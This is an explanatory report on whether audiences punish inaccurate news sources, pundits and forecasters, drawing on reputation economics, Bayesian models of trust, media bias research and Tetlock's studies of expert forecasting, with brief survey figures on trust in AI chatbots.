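# Whether audiences punish inaccurate sources, and what that predicts for AI

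## What it takes for an audience to punish an inaccurate source

People get most of their beliefs about politics, markets, medicine and the weather from what others tell them. In this report, a source is any person, outlet, institution or AI system whose statements people use to form beliefs, such as a newspaper, a credit rating agency, a family doctor or a chatbot. Punishment is whatever a source loses because it was wrong, whether trust, audience or income. How often sources are punished, and how severely, matters for the quality of public information. It also matters for AI, because many people expect the market to push AI companies towards accuracy, as it supposedly pushes newspapers and forecasters.

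Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists had long regarded reputations and brand names as private ways to make firms keep their promises without a court. They trace a version of the idea to Adam Smith, who attributed the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers to the precious metals that customers entrusted to them. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that prints falsehoods should lose its readers to one that does not.

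Klein and Leffler's model assumes that consumers know which firm made each product, tell one another about bad quality at no cost, never forget it, and all stop buying from a firm that has cheated. None of these assumptions is obviously true of somebody reading headlines on a phone. So whether inaccurate sources lose their audience is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from source to source.

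### Five steps from an error to a loss

An error has to pass through five steps before it hurts the source that made it. It can stop at any of them:

1. The audience notices the error. (A reader picks up the wrong date for a battle from a magazine, never has occasion to look it up, and repeats it for life.)
2. The audience blames the right source. (Somebody passes on a false story at work as a thing "on Facebook". A colleague corrects it, and neither can name the site that published it.)
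3. The audience lowers its estimate of that source. (A walker, soaked after a dry forecast, decides that nobody can predict the weather in the hills and thinks as well of the forecaster as before.)
4. The audience changes what it reads, buys or follows. (A commuter considers the free paper at the station rubbish and picks it up every morning anyway.)
5. The change reaches the source's income or career. (A household gives up on a news channel but keeps the cable package, and the channel goes on collecting its part of the monthly fee.)

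The walker may well be right. Under Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a belief in proportion to the evidence, some errors should hardly lower an estimate at all.

If four in five errors survived each of the five steps, about a third of all errors would lead to punishment (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). If half survived each step, the figure would be 3%. These rates are invented, and real steps are not independent of one another, but they show how a source can escape punishment for most of its errors even if no step fails badly. When a source keeps its audience, the audience may never have found the errors, or it may have found them and not cared, and these problems need different remedies. A track record, meaning a public, scored history of a source's past statements, raises the noticing rate, the share of errors that the audience finds out about, but it doesn't affect people who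 know about the errors and stay anyway.

*I saw the News on Facebook*, a study from Oxford's Reuters Institute, directly measured part of the blame step by testing whether people remembered which site a story was on. It followed the desktop browsing of a British panel for four weeks in spring 2017, and asked panellists to name the site between 10 and 48 hours after they had opened a story. People who had reached the story from elsewhere on the same site named it correctly 81% of the time, compared with 47% of the time for those who came from social media and 37% for those who came from a search engine. The social media and search groups remembered the platform (67% and 57%) better than the publisher. Most of those who failed to name the site chose "I can't remember", and the next most common wrong answer was the BBC.

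The study measured whether readers remembered the outlet, not whether they blamed it, since nobody had told them that a story was false. Still, readers can hardly hold an error against an outlet they cannot name. The gap is much smaller among people reading their main source of news, who named it 92% of the time when they came directly, 80% when they came from social media and 72% when they came from search. An outlet's regular readers are therefore the most able to blame it, and passing visitors mostly cannot.

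When an AI answer gets a news story wrong, readers can blame the outlet it cites even if the outlet did nothing wrong. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported on a BBC survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 35% held the cited news outlet responsible for the AI's mistake. Klein and Leffler make the general point in a footnote that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm bears only part of the loss from its own poor work.

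### Trust and reliance, accuracy and calibration

Surveys mostly measure stated trust, which is how far people say they believe a source. Reliance is what they do, such as reading a source, following it, paying for it or acting on it, and it often differs from stated trust. In 2026, 37% of respondents in a survey of 48 markets said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Reuters Institute began measuring in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. In the same survey, social media and video networks overtook both television news and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way of getting news. Trust does not explain this shift, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) suggests that people open social media for many reasons and come across news while there, so low trust need not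 keep them away.

The same survey found that 20% of the general population trusts news from chatbots, while weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Trust was 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't, so the 20% figure mostly reflects the views of people who don't use them. A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust. Across countries, trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, which the institute attributes to chatbot use being a more deliberate choice.

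Trust and reliance are only loosely connected. *Do People Watch What They Do Not Trust?* (Tsfati and Cappella, 2003) found in four large data sets that people sceptical of the media consumed less mainstream news and more non-mainstream news. But many sceptics keep watching mainstream news, and a second paper by Tsfati and Cappella, *Why do people watch news they do not trust?*, examined whether the link depends on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking things through. A fall in stated trust after a scandal is therefore weak evidence of punishment unless reliance falls too. A fall in reliance alone is also weak evidence, since an outlet can lose half its readers to a new paywall and keep its reputation.

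A source's accuracy is the share of its checkable statements that are true. Its calibration is how closely the confidence it states matches how often it turns out right. A forecaster who is right on 80% of her calls but claims to be certain of every one is more accurate, but less well calibrated, than one who is right on 60% and gives each call a 60% probability. A client who trusts the first forecaster's certainty and stakes everything on one of her calls has a one in five chance of losing it.

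Audiences that react to single misses cannot tell an inaccurate forecaster from a well-calibrated one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days should expect about three dry days, and on each, somebody carrying an umbrella will think the forecast was wrong. If she loses clients each time, she has a good reason to stop giving numbers.

### Which errors a user can see

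How many errors an audience notices depends a lot on what kind of good it is consuming. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge only by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their typical example was a repair.

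Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain why a repair is hard to judge. The customer does not know what the car needed. If it still does not run afterwards, he knows that something went wrong, but if it does run, he cannot tell an adjustment from a needless new engine. They cite a US Department of Transportation survey that put unnecessary repairs at more than half of the total, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' households may be healthier, so not all of that gap need be oversold surgery, but it is what one would expect if sellers behave better towards buyers who can check.

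Statements are seldom search goods, meaning goods whose quality buyers can judge before buying, because a reader who could check a claim before relying on it would rarely need the source. Readers can judge fluency, confidence and layout in advance, but these are not the same as accuracy.

A weather forecast is about the best example of an experience good, because the user can look out of the window the next day and see whether it rained. But one day's weather can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was the right forecast, so a user who keeps no tally of forecasts and outcomes is in much the same position as the man with the repaired car.

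A stock tip is harder to judge. The buyer can see whether the share went up, as with an experience good, but the tipster's skill is a credence good unless somebody compares a long run of tips with the market as a whole. Shares rise and fall together and by chance, so a useless tipster will be right about half the time in a flat market and more often in a rising one.

Medical advice is usually a credence good, meaning that patients can't reliably judge its quality even after following it. Many complaints clear up on their own, so patients may credit bad advice when they recover or blame good advice when they stay ill. Only serious errors are noticeable, and even then the harm often appears late and could have several other causes.

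These classes can change, because people can pool what they learn. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), a field experiment, customers who consulted online ratings were better at finding repairers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices, particularly on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. Customers who shared a shaky diagnosis with the seller paid more on average than customers who had no diagnosis.

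### When reputation keeps quality up

Suppose now that the audience does notice some of the time. Whether that is enough to keep a seller honest depends on what the seller stands to lose. Say it earns a profit π in each period in which it keeps up its standard, and could save a cost c by letting the standard slip for one period. With probability d the customers find out, and all of them leave for good. The profits they would have brought, starting next period, are worth π / r today, where r is the discount rate, the rate at which the seller marks down money that arrives a period later. The slip gains c and loses, on average, d times π / r. The seller keeps its standard if

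c ≤ d × π / r

A seller who planned to cut quality in every period until caught would face the same inequality.

This simplifies a result that Klein and Leffler and Carl Shapiro reached in different ways. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) shows that sellers can profit from cutting quality until buyers catch on, and that only a price premium on good products stops them. The working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the algebra. A seller that cuts quality and leaves the market collects one period's profit plus the cost saved, π + c. A seller that stays honest collects π now and π / r afterwards. Staying honest is at least as profitable if the premium π is at least r times the cost saved, which is the inequality above with detection certain. When buyers detect quality only some of the time, Shapiro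 divides r by the chance that they do.

Take c = 1, π = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The future profits are worth 5, so d must be at least 0.2: customers have to catch one slip in five. If they catch one in ten, the expected loss is 0.5 against a saving of 1, and cutting pays. If the profit falls to 0.1 a period, they must catch every slip, and below that no amount of vigilance will do. This last case is Klein and Leffler's main result. Even if every customer heard of every lapse, a firm selling at the perfectly competitive price would cheat, because it earns nothing above its costs and so has nothing to lose. (They assume managers who "place no value on honesty per se", which is harsher than most people would be about journalists or doctors.)

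Shapiro lists four things that act like a large discount rate, r: infrequent purchases, long delays before quality shows, customers who are slow to revise their opinion, and attributes that are hard to detect, such as safety features. At 5% a year, r is about 0.00014 for something people buy daily and 0.65 for something they buy once a decade. With c and π as before, the daily seller stays honest if customers catch at least one slip in 3,650. The once-a-decade seller would need a detection rate of 1.3, which is impossible, although word of mouth between buyers can in effect shorten the interval.

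This arithmetic implies that a daily newspaper should be one of the best-disciplined sellers in the economy, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that everyone who finds out leaves for good. If each discovery costs the paper only a thousandth of its profit, the required detection rate rises from one in 3,650 to more than one in four. At a ten-thousandth, reputation cannot maintain the standard at any detection rate. The detection rate d covers only noticing and correct blame, while the last three steps determine how much of π is at stake.

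Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that better firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation generally works imperfectly because it rewards good work with a delay. When sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower level than fully informed buyers would get.

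For a source of information, c is the wage of the fact-checker it does not hire or the hours a pundit does not spend reading. It can also include the extra audience that a false story may draw. These models leave that out because their buyers all prefer better quality at a given price. When a false story does draw more readers, the source gains them as well as saving money, so the noticing rate needed to deter it is higher.

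## How much an error should cost a source: Bayesian models of credibility

People who learn that a source was wrong have to decide how much to trust it next time. Abandoning every source after one mistake would leave them nothing to read, but ignoring the mistake would waste evidence about the source's reliability. Bayesian updating gives a reduction in trust between these extremes, provided that the audience has some idea of what good and poor sources are like. Without that benchmark, nobody can tell whether an audience that barely reacts to an error is being too lenient or sensible.

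### What one error should cost

Suppose a reader thinks that newspapers come in two kinds. Good ones get 95% of their checkable statements right and poor ones 70%. She is 80% sure that hers is good, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Then she catches it in an error. Good newspapers err in 5% of their statements and poor ones in 30%, so an error is six times as likely from a poor newspaper as from a good one. Bayes' rule turns this into a new opinion:

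new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the source is good, divided by its probability if the source is poor. Here it is 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth. The odds that the newspaper is good therefore fall from 4 to 0.67, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

A correct report changes her belief much less. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, because poor newspapers are also right most of the time. She needs about six correct reports to get back to 0.8. It can therefore be rational to lose trust faster than one gains it.

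The reader's trust in the newspaper has halved, but she should still think its next statement 80% likely to be true, down from 90% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70) before the error. If the other newspapers available to her are no better than that, she should keep reading this one. A reader can therefore have good reason to report much less trust in a source while relying on it as much as before.

How much trust a source should lose also depends on its prior reputation. A reader who was 99% sure her newspaper was reliable should still be 94% sure after the error, whereas one who was 50% sure should drop to 14%. An old and respected outlet can therefore survive a mistake that would ruin a new one, even if its readers aren't complacent.

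The asymmetry reverses when even good sources are usually wrong. If good predictors of stock market crashes are right 30% of the time and poor ones 5%, a correct call multiplies the odds that a source is good by six, while a wrong call reduces them by only about a quarter. It therefore takes about six misses to cancel one hit, so an audience that keeps listening for years to someone who once predicted a crash is not necessarily foolish.

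*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured this asymmetry in the ordinary case, where good advisers are usually right. In three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they will pay for it, participants formed opinions of advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv and Kleinberger connect this with the negativity effect, the tendency for bad facts about a person to count for more than good ones. The arithmetic above predicts an asymmetry in the same direction without any such tendency. A task in which good advisers usually miss could separate the two explanations, because a Bayesian would gain trust faster than she lost it, while a person with a general bias towards bad news would not.

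People also discount advice before they know of any error by the adviser. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's estimate for each, and let them revise, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers came from a similar student population, so equal weighting (0.5) would have been reasonable. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, which left the advisers with less influence to lose if they made an error.

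So far, each claim has been either right or wrong. When a source also states its confidence, how much trust it loses for a miss should depend on how confident it was. Suppose an audience is 80% sure that a forecaster is well calibrated, and the alternative is that her predictions come true half the time whatever confidence she states. If something she called 70% likely fails to happen, that 80% should fall only to 71%. If she had called it 95% likely, it should fall to 29%. An audience that reacts the same way to both misses is ignoring the information in her stated confidence.

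### Errors that nobody reports back

The newspaper reader caught the error because she checked. Suppose instead that she hears of only one error in ten. An error she hears of should lower her trust in the newspaper as much as before, as long as she is equally likely to hear of a good newspaper's errors and a poor one's. But she should need about 70 reports she has heard nothing bad about, instead of six, to restore her trust, because each one is now very weak evidence of quality.

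A less careful reader counts every report as correct unless she hears otherwise. Her trust in a newspaper rises over time if she hears of errors in fewer than about one in seven of its reports. A poor newspaper makes errors in 30% of its reports, but she hears of errors in only 3% of all its reports, so she gradually becomes convinced that it is good. She would have to hear about nearly half of its errors to conclude that it is poor.

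### Judging a source by what one already believes

The truth of many statements never becomes known, or comes out long after people have stopped caring. The audience can then only compare what a source says with its own prior beliefs. Yaniv's students, who received no feedback on the answers, gave less weight to an estimate the further it lay from their own. In his example, a person guesses that two places are 10 miles apart, then hears 15 miles from one adviser and 80 from another. The second adviser may be right, but he looks like a bad judge of distance.

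A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. A source is either perfect, always reporting the truth, or a coin-flipper that says A or B at random, and the audience thinks these equally likely. It is also 90% sure that A is true. If the source reports B, a perfect source would have done so only if B were true, which has a probability of 0.1, while a coin-flipper would have done so half the time. The probability that the source is perfect falls from 0.5 to 0.17:

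(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

If the source reports A, the same sum with 0.9 in place of 0.1 gives 0.64. Reporting something the audience did not expect reduces trust in the source by two thirds, even though no error has come to light. If the audience later learns that B was true, trust in the source that reported it rises to 0.67, slightly above the 0.64 for an unconfirmed report of A. If a report turns out to be false, trust in the source drops to zero, because a perfect source never errs.

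Now take a source that cares only about its reputation and has evidence that makes it 70% sure of B. If nothing ever comes out, it does better to say A. It should say B only if the audience is more than about 64% likely to learn the truth. Even if it were certain of B, it would need that chance to be above 42%. (These thresholds assume that the audience suspects nothing and takes every report as honest.)

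*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) builds a full model on this idea, in which the audience does suspect. The world is in one of two states, A or B, and consumers want only to know which. They think A has probability θ, which is at least one half. A news outlet is high-quality with a probability that consumers know, and otherwise normal. A high-quality outlet always learns the truth and prints it. A normal outlet gets a signal that is right with probability π, and it may print what the signal indicates or the opposite. The model assumes that π is greater than θ, so a normal outlet's signal is good enough to overturn what consumers expected. After the report, consumers learn the truth with probability μ. They then form an opinion of the outlet, and the better the opinion, the more the outlet earns later.

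When μ is zero, consumers have only the report to go on. A high-quality outlet reports A exactly as often as A is true, with probability θ. An honest normal outlet would report A less often, because some of its signals are mistaken, and mistakes show up mostly where A was the truth. A report of A would therefore be a mark of quality, and the normal outlet would want to print more of them. It stops only when it reports A just as often as a high-quality outlet does. To get there it prints every A signal honestly and turns a fraction of its B signals into A:

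share of B signals suppressed = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

With θ at 0.9 and π at 0.95, that share is 29%. The outlet's accuracy falls only from 95% to about 94%, because B is rarely true. But when B is true, the outlet reports it 68% of the time instead of 95%. An outlet can therefore have high accuracy while hiding much of the news that would surprise its readers. In this example, the stories it suppresses are about twice as likely to be true as false.

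When μ is 1, consumers always learn the truth, and the incentive to slant disappears. A normal outlet that contradicts the truth reveals that it is not of high quality, so it prints the state it thinks more likely, which is the one its signal indicates. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that for μ between 0 and 1, there is a threshold above which the outlet is honest. Below it, the outlet slants more when the truth comes out less often and when the audience believes more firmly in A.

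Nobody in the model wants slanted news, and the slant can leave everyone worse off. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if high-quality outlets are rare enough, forcing the outlet to report its signal honestly would raise its profits without harming consumers. Without such a rule, the outlet cannot commit to honest reporting, because each time it prints an unexpected story it loses trust that it could have kept by slanting the story.

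The model predicts little slant where outcomes soon become clear, as in weather forecasting, and more in coverage of foreign wars or the effects of taxes. It also predicts that competition reduces slant, because a rival may publish the truth, but not if one owner controls all the outlets. In 2004 CBS News broadcast a story about President Bush's National Guard service based on possibly forged documents, and apologised after doubts emerged. Shapiro told Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* that a market owned entirely by CBS might not have produced that response. In a more systematic comparison, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television news before the 2000 election treated Bush and Gore more equally in markets with more competition. Markets with more stations also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

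A rival theory is that people enjoy hearing that they are right. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer built a model on that assumption, in which competition makes outlets cater more closely to their readers' beliefs. Surveys of trust do little to settle which theory is right, because both predict that people will trust outlets that share their views. In one survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives and under 15% of liberals believed all or most of what Fox News said, with the pattern reversed for National Public Radio. Both theories also allow an outlet to lose its audience for being right, as Fox News did in 2020 when it reported an election result that many of its viewers rejected. The theories differ on whether people should come back once good evidence arrives. They should if they want the truth, but not if they want comfort.

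A reader who wants only the truth may still do best with an outlet that leans her way. Montanari and Nunnari (2024) study two sources, one that favors A and one that favors B. Each reports the truth when it knows it and otherwise reports the answer it favors. Suppose the reader is 80% sure of A and each source knows the truth half the time. The source that favors A says B only when it knows B is true, so its reports of B are conclusive, and following it makes her right 90% of the time. The source that favors B also says B when it doesn't know. Its reports of B are more likely wrong than right, so they should not change her mind, and she is still right only 80% of the time. In the experiment, subjects tended to choose the source on their own side when the two were equally reliable. When one was more reliable, they were more likely to consult it, even if they began with strong beliefs. Loyalty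 to a like-minded outlet is therefore poor evidence that its audience does not care about accuracy.

### Revising the claim and the source together

A report of B should also change how likely the audience thinks B is. In the example of the perfect source and the coin-flipper, belief in B rises from 10% to 25%, even though trust in the source falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

This is the model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. Their reliable source is always right, and their unreliable one says yes at random with a fixed probability, here set to one half. A source that contradicts itself even once about the same claim cannot be reliable in this sense, so the model suits a witness who speaks once better than a newspaper. Erik Olsson's 2011 model does not divide sources into two types. Instead, the listener assigns probabilities to all the possible rates at which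 the source is right, from never to always, and updates them after each report. A source that is right less than half the time is then still useful, because a listener who knows this can treat its reports as evidence for the opposite.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared the two and found a weakness in how people apply them. Take a listener who is 10% sure of B and thinks that a laboratory is right about two thirds of the time, though she is unsure of the figure and gives some weight to every rate from 0 to 1. The laboratory runs four separate tests of B, and all come out positive. Her belief in B after each test depends on how she handles her trust in the laboratory:

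| Positive tests so far | Trust fixed at two thirds | Olsson's rule, one test at a time | All tests judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 21% | 25% |
| 3 | 47% | 19% | 31% |
| 4 | 64% | 14% | 36% |

Under Olsson's rule, the third positive test lowers her confidence in B. The first two results have already reduced her trust in the laboratory to 0.47, and once her trust is below one half, she treats each further positive as evidence against B. She has no stake in the matter and starts out mildly trusting, yet she comes to distrust a source that may be right every time.

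The trouble comes from updating one report at a time. After the first test her two opinions are linked, because if B is true the laboratory is probably good, and if B is false it is probably poor. Under Olsson's rule she stores them as separate numbers and loses that link. If she judges all the tests together she keeps it, and her belief in B then rises with every positive result. But as Merdes and colleagues point out, this requires her to remember every past report and redo the calculation each time, which hardly anybody could do with a newspaper.

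They then simulated listeners who each received ten reports from a single source, varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1, and measured the error in the listeners' final beliefs. Listeners who revised their trust as reports came in did hardly better than those who kept it fixed at two thirds, and neither group did well when the source was a habitual liar. Accurate background knowledge of how often such claims are true reduced the error when sources were unreliable. But when that knowledge was strong, listeners relied on it so heavily that they virtually ignored the reports.

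In groups, the errors can become permanent. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated networks of 50 people who gathered evidence about a true claim and talked to their neighbours. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, networks whose members revised their trust in one another moved towards the truth faster at first, but networks with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the network split into camps with opposite beliefs, and each camp could count the other's messages as support for its own belief. The simulated people had no political loyalties and no wish to be proved right, so disagreement alone was enough to make them distrust each other, and that distrust kept them from agreeing.

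Real people seem to do something similar. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how a message's content changes trust in its source. Merdes and colleagues read the results as a sign that lay people revise belief and trust together in simple scenarios. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch on sources that vouch for an unlikely hypothesis also supports Bovens and Hartmann's account. These are short laboratory tasks, and they do not establish that anyone follows the equations over years of reading the same newspaper.

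A listener can avoid judging a source by her own expectations if she independently learns whether its claims are true. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes this outcome-based updating from updating on one's own expectations. A pregnancy test is the standard example, since everybody eventually finds out whether the test was right. A source with such a track record can contradict its audience and keep its credibility, whereas a source whose claims nobody can check will gain or lose trust mainly by agreeing or disagreeing with its audience.

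### Forecasters who protect their reputation

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested whether people shade their reports to look competent, using a laboratory experiment at Bocconi University in Milan. Each ball had a coloured core, which stood for the truth, inside a coloured shell, which stood for a forecaster's evidence. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half were orange, regardless of the core. A computer drew a ball from either urn with equal probability. The forecaster saw the shell and reported a colour. An evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The forecaster earned more when this estimate was higher, and so had an incentive to look well informed.

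Six cores in ten were blue in the less certain condition, and eight in ten in the more certain one. Forecasters had to report blue if they saw blue but could report either colour if they saw orange, and they chose their plan before seeing the ball. Each of the 94 participants stayed a forecaster or an evaluator for 64 rounds, with new partners each round.

In the second half of the rounds, when participants had some experience, forecasters planned to report blue whatever they saw 51% of the time in the less certain condition and 63% in the more certain one. The theory predicts this difference. In the more certain condition, eight in ten cores are blue, and four of the seven orange shells across the two urns have blue cores, so a forecaster who sees orange should still report blue. In the less certain condition, six in ten cores are blue, but two thirds of the orange shells have orange cores,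 so a forecaster who sees orange should report it honestly.

The 51% of plans that were dishonest in the less certain condition are harder to explain, because honesty paid slightly better there, given how the evaluators behaved. About 41% of forecasters misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were mostly truthful in both, even where honesty earned them less. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that believed every report, which gave forecasters more reason to be honest, truthful plans in the less certain condition rose from 49% to about 66%.

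In *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani told Todesco that firms should trust experts more when the matter is uncertain, because experts then have the least reason to repeat what everyone already thinks. The experiment simplifies a real career, since the forecasters did not build a reputation over time and their pay depended entirely on looking informed. But the evaluators saw the true colour in every round, which is better feedback than most audiences get, and misreporting was still common.

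The evaluators were also too harsh. In the more certain condition, when a forecaster reported blue and the core was orange, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, but 44% would have been right given how often forecasters misreported. This excess harshness reduced the reward for misreporting, and Meloso and colleagues suggest making forecasters' past accuracy more visible, as the website TipRanks does for financial analysts.

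Judging forecasters on accuracy alone would not have solved the problem in the more certain condition, however. A forecaster who always said blue was right 80% of the time, and an honest one only 75%. The dishonest plan scored better but told the evaluator nothing new. This was partly because forecasters could name only one colour. A forecaster who could give probabilities would say that the core was 92% likely to be blue after a blue shell and 57% likely after an orange one. Both forecasts would favour blue, but the difference between them would reveal which shell she had seen. If her pay depended on the squared gap between those probabilities and the outcomes, known as the Brier score, honesty would also earn her the most.

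## Political pundits and sports forecasters

Television producers do not pay commentators according to their Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of forecasts. Until the 1980s hardly anybody kept the records needed to calculate these scores for political experts, so nobody could say whether the experts audiences saw most often were also the most accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such records in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

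### How Tetlock scored the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and promised them anonymity. Metaxas and Leigh (2013), in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, report that the group made 27,450 judgments over two decades. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts gave each outcome a mark from 0 to 10, with the three marks adding up to 10.

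Each expert received one score for calibration and one for discrimination, which measures whether she gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not. Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that gives each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. Because one of the three always happens, the chimpanzee has perfect calibration but no discrimination. As expected, the experts beat it on discrimination and lost to it on calibration. On the combined score, which is more informative, they finished only slightly ahead. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) add in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

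Much of the experts' inaccuracy came from overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. People with dramatic views of the future did far worse. *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios, of which 15% came true, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% came true. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the optimists' forecasts work out to about 0.38. Giving each of those scenarios a one in three chance would have scored 0.16.

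The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had chosen hard and controversial questions, and that experts would have looked much better on questions that most of them get right and most laymen get wrong. This is a good reason not to conclude that expertise is worthless, but it does less to defend pundits, since programmes seldom invite two guests to discuss something on which all experts agree.

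The experts' accuracy also varied, mainly with how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, did much worse than random guessing. Foxes draw on many ideas, change their minds more easily and often say "however". They beat random guessing and occasionally the rule that predicted no change, though not by much.

### Whether fame makes experts worse

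According to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), doctorates, experience and access to classified data made almost no difference to accuracy. The only consistent difference was that better-known experts did worse. Tetlock has said that the experts he calls hedgehogs, a label for their thinking style, make more mistakes but get more Google hits. But Metaxas and Leigh note that when Tetlock directly compared Google hits with accuracy, he found no evidence that famous experts differed from obscure ones.

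These statements can all be true if the link is weak. Tetlock's book reports that experts with a more balanced way of thinking were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). If thinking style were the only thing connecting overconfidence with fame, the correlation between those two would be about 0.37 × 0.28, or 0.10. With 284 experts, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.06, so a study of that size could easily miss one of 0.10. If audiences or editors rewarded accuracy, one would expect famous experts to be better forecasters. Tetlock's data give no support to that claim and only weak support to the claim that they are worse.

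Tetlock thinks that fame and overconfidence influence each other. Producers select for overconfidence. Given a choice between a guest who predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects little change, most would book the first. Fame may also encourage overconfidence, since commentators competing for airtime are tempted to claim more knowledge than they have. A single set of correlations cannot separate these effects. That would require scoring the same experts before and after they became famous.

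Luck could produce the pattern too. Suppose 200 commentators each predict a different upheaval, each with a 5% chance of happening. About ten of them will be right, and producers will invite those ten. Their next bold predictions will be wrong 95% of the time, like those of the other 190. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs have made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years but are right less often than foxes. Enough misses should cancel a hit, as in the earlier stock market crash example, but only if the audience hears about them, and pundits advertise their hits rather than their misses.

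Tetlock's experts were anonymous, so no audience saw their scores. His study shows that fame does not track accuracy, but it can't show how audiences react when they know a pundit's record. Public cases are mixed. In 2006 William Kristol, the editor of *The Weekly Standard*, said that Barack Obama would not win a single primary against Hillary Clinton. Ten years later he was still a prominent pundit, and WNYC Studios reported that he routinely admitted to being a poor forecaster. Dick Morris predicted a landslide for Mitt Romney in 2012. A week after Romney lost, Morris told Fox News that he had felt it was his duty to say so while the campaign was struggling. Fox News did not renew his contract in 2013. Kristol's readers may have wanted his arguments and ignored his forecasts. Tetlock's explanation is that hedgehogs usually belong to political movements, and a movement has reasons to keep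 a loyal advocate who is bad at forecasting.

### Forecasts that nobody can mark wrong

Many pundits make no predictions definite enough to be proved wrong. Metaxas and Leigh searched the transcripts of two Australian political programmes, *Insiders* and *Meet the Press*, for the three months before the 2007 and 2010 federal elections. They counted only forecasts that later events could prove false. In 32 hours of television they found 20, and judged 13 correct.

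Most of the forecasts were about minor matters. On *Insiders*, six of the 15 concerned the date of the next election. On *Meet the Press*, party strategists made four of the five, all in favour of their own side, and three were wrong. The rest of the talk about the future was full of phrases such as "could be", "who knows?" and "wait and see". One panellist, asked in 2010 to name a seat that might produce a surprise, chose Canning in Western Australia, praised Labor's candidate and advised viewers to "watch Canning". The candidate lost, but Canning swung towards her while the rest of the state swung against her party. Metaxas and Leigh could not decide whether the panellist had been right.

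Vague hedging is easy to confuse with the caution of the forecasters Tetlock calls foxes. A forecaster who says 60% is also unsure, but others can check her numbers over many forecasts. Tetlock said on Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* that people take "distinct possibility" to mean anything from about 20% to about 80%. A pundit who uses the phrase can claim credit if the event happens and excuse himself if it does not.

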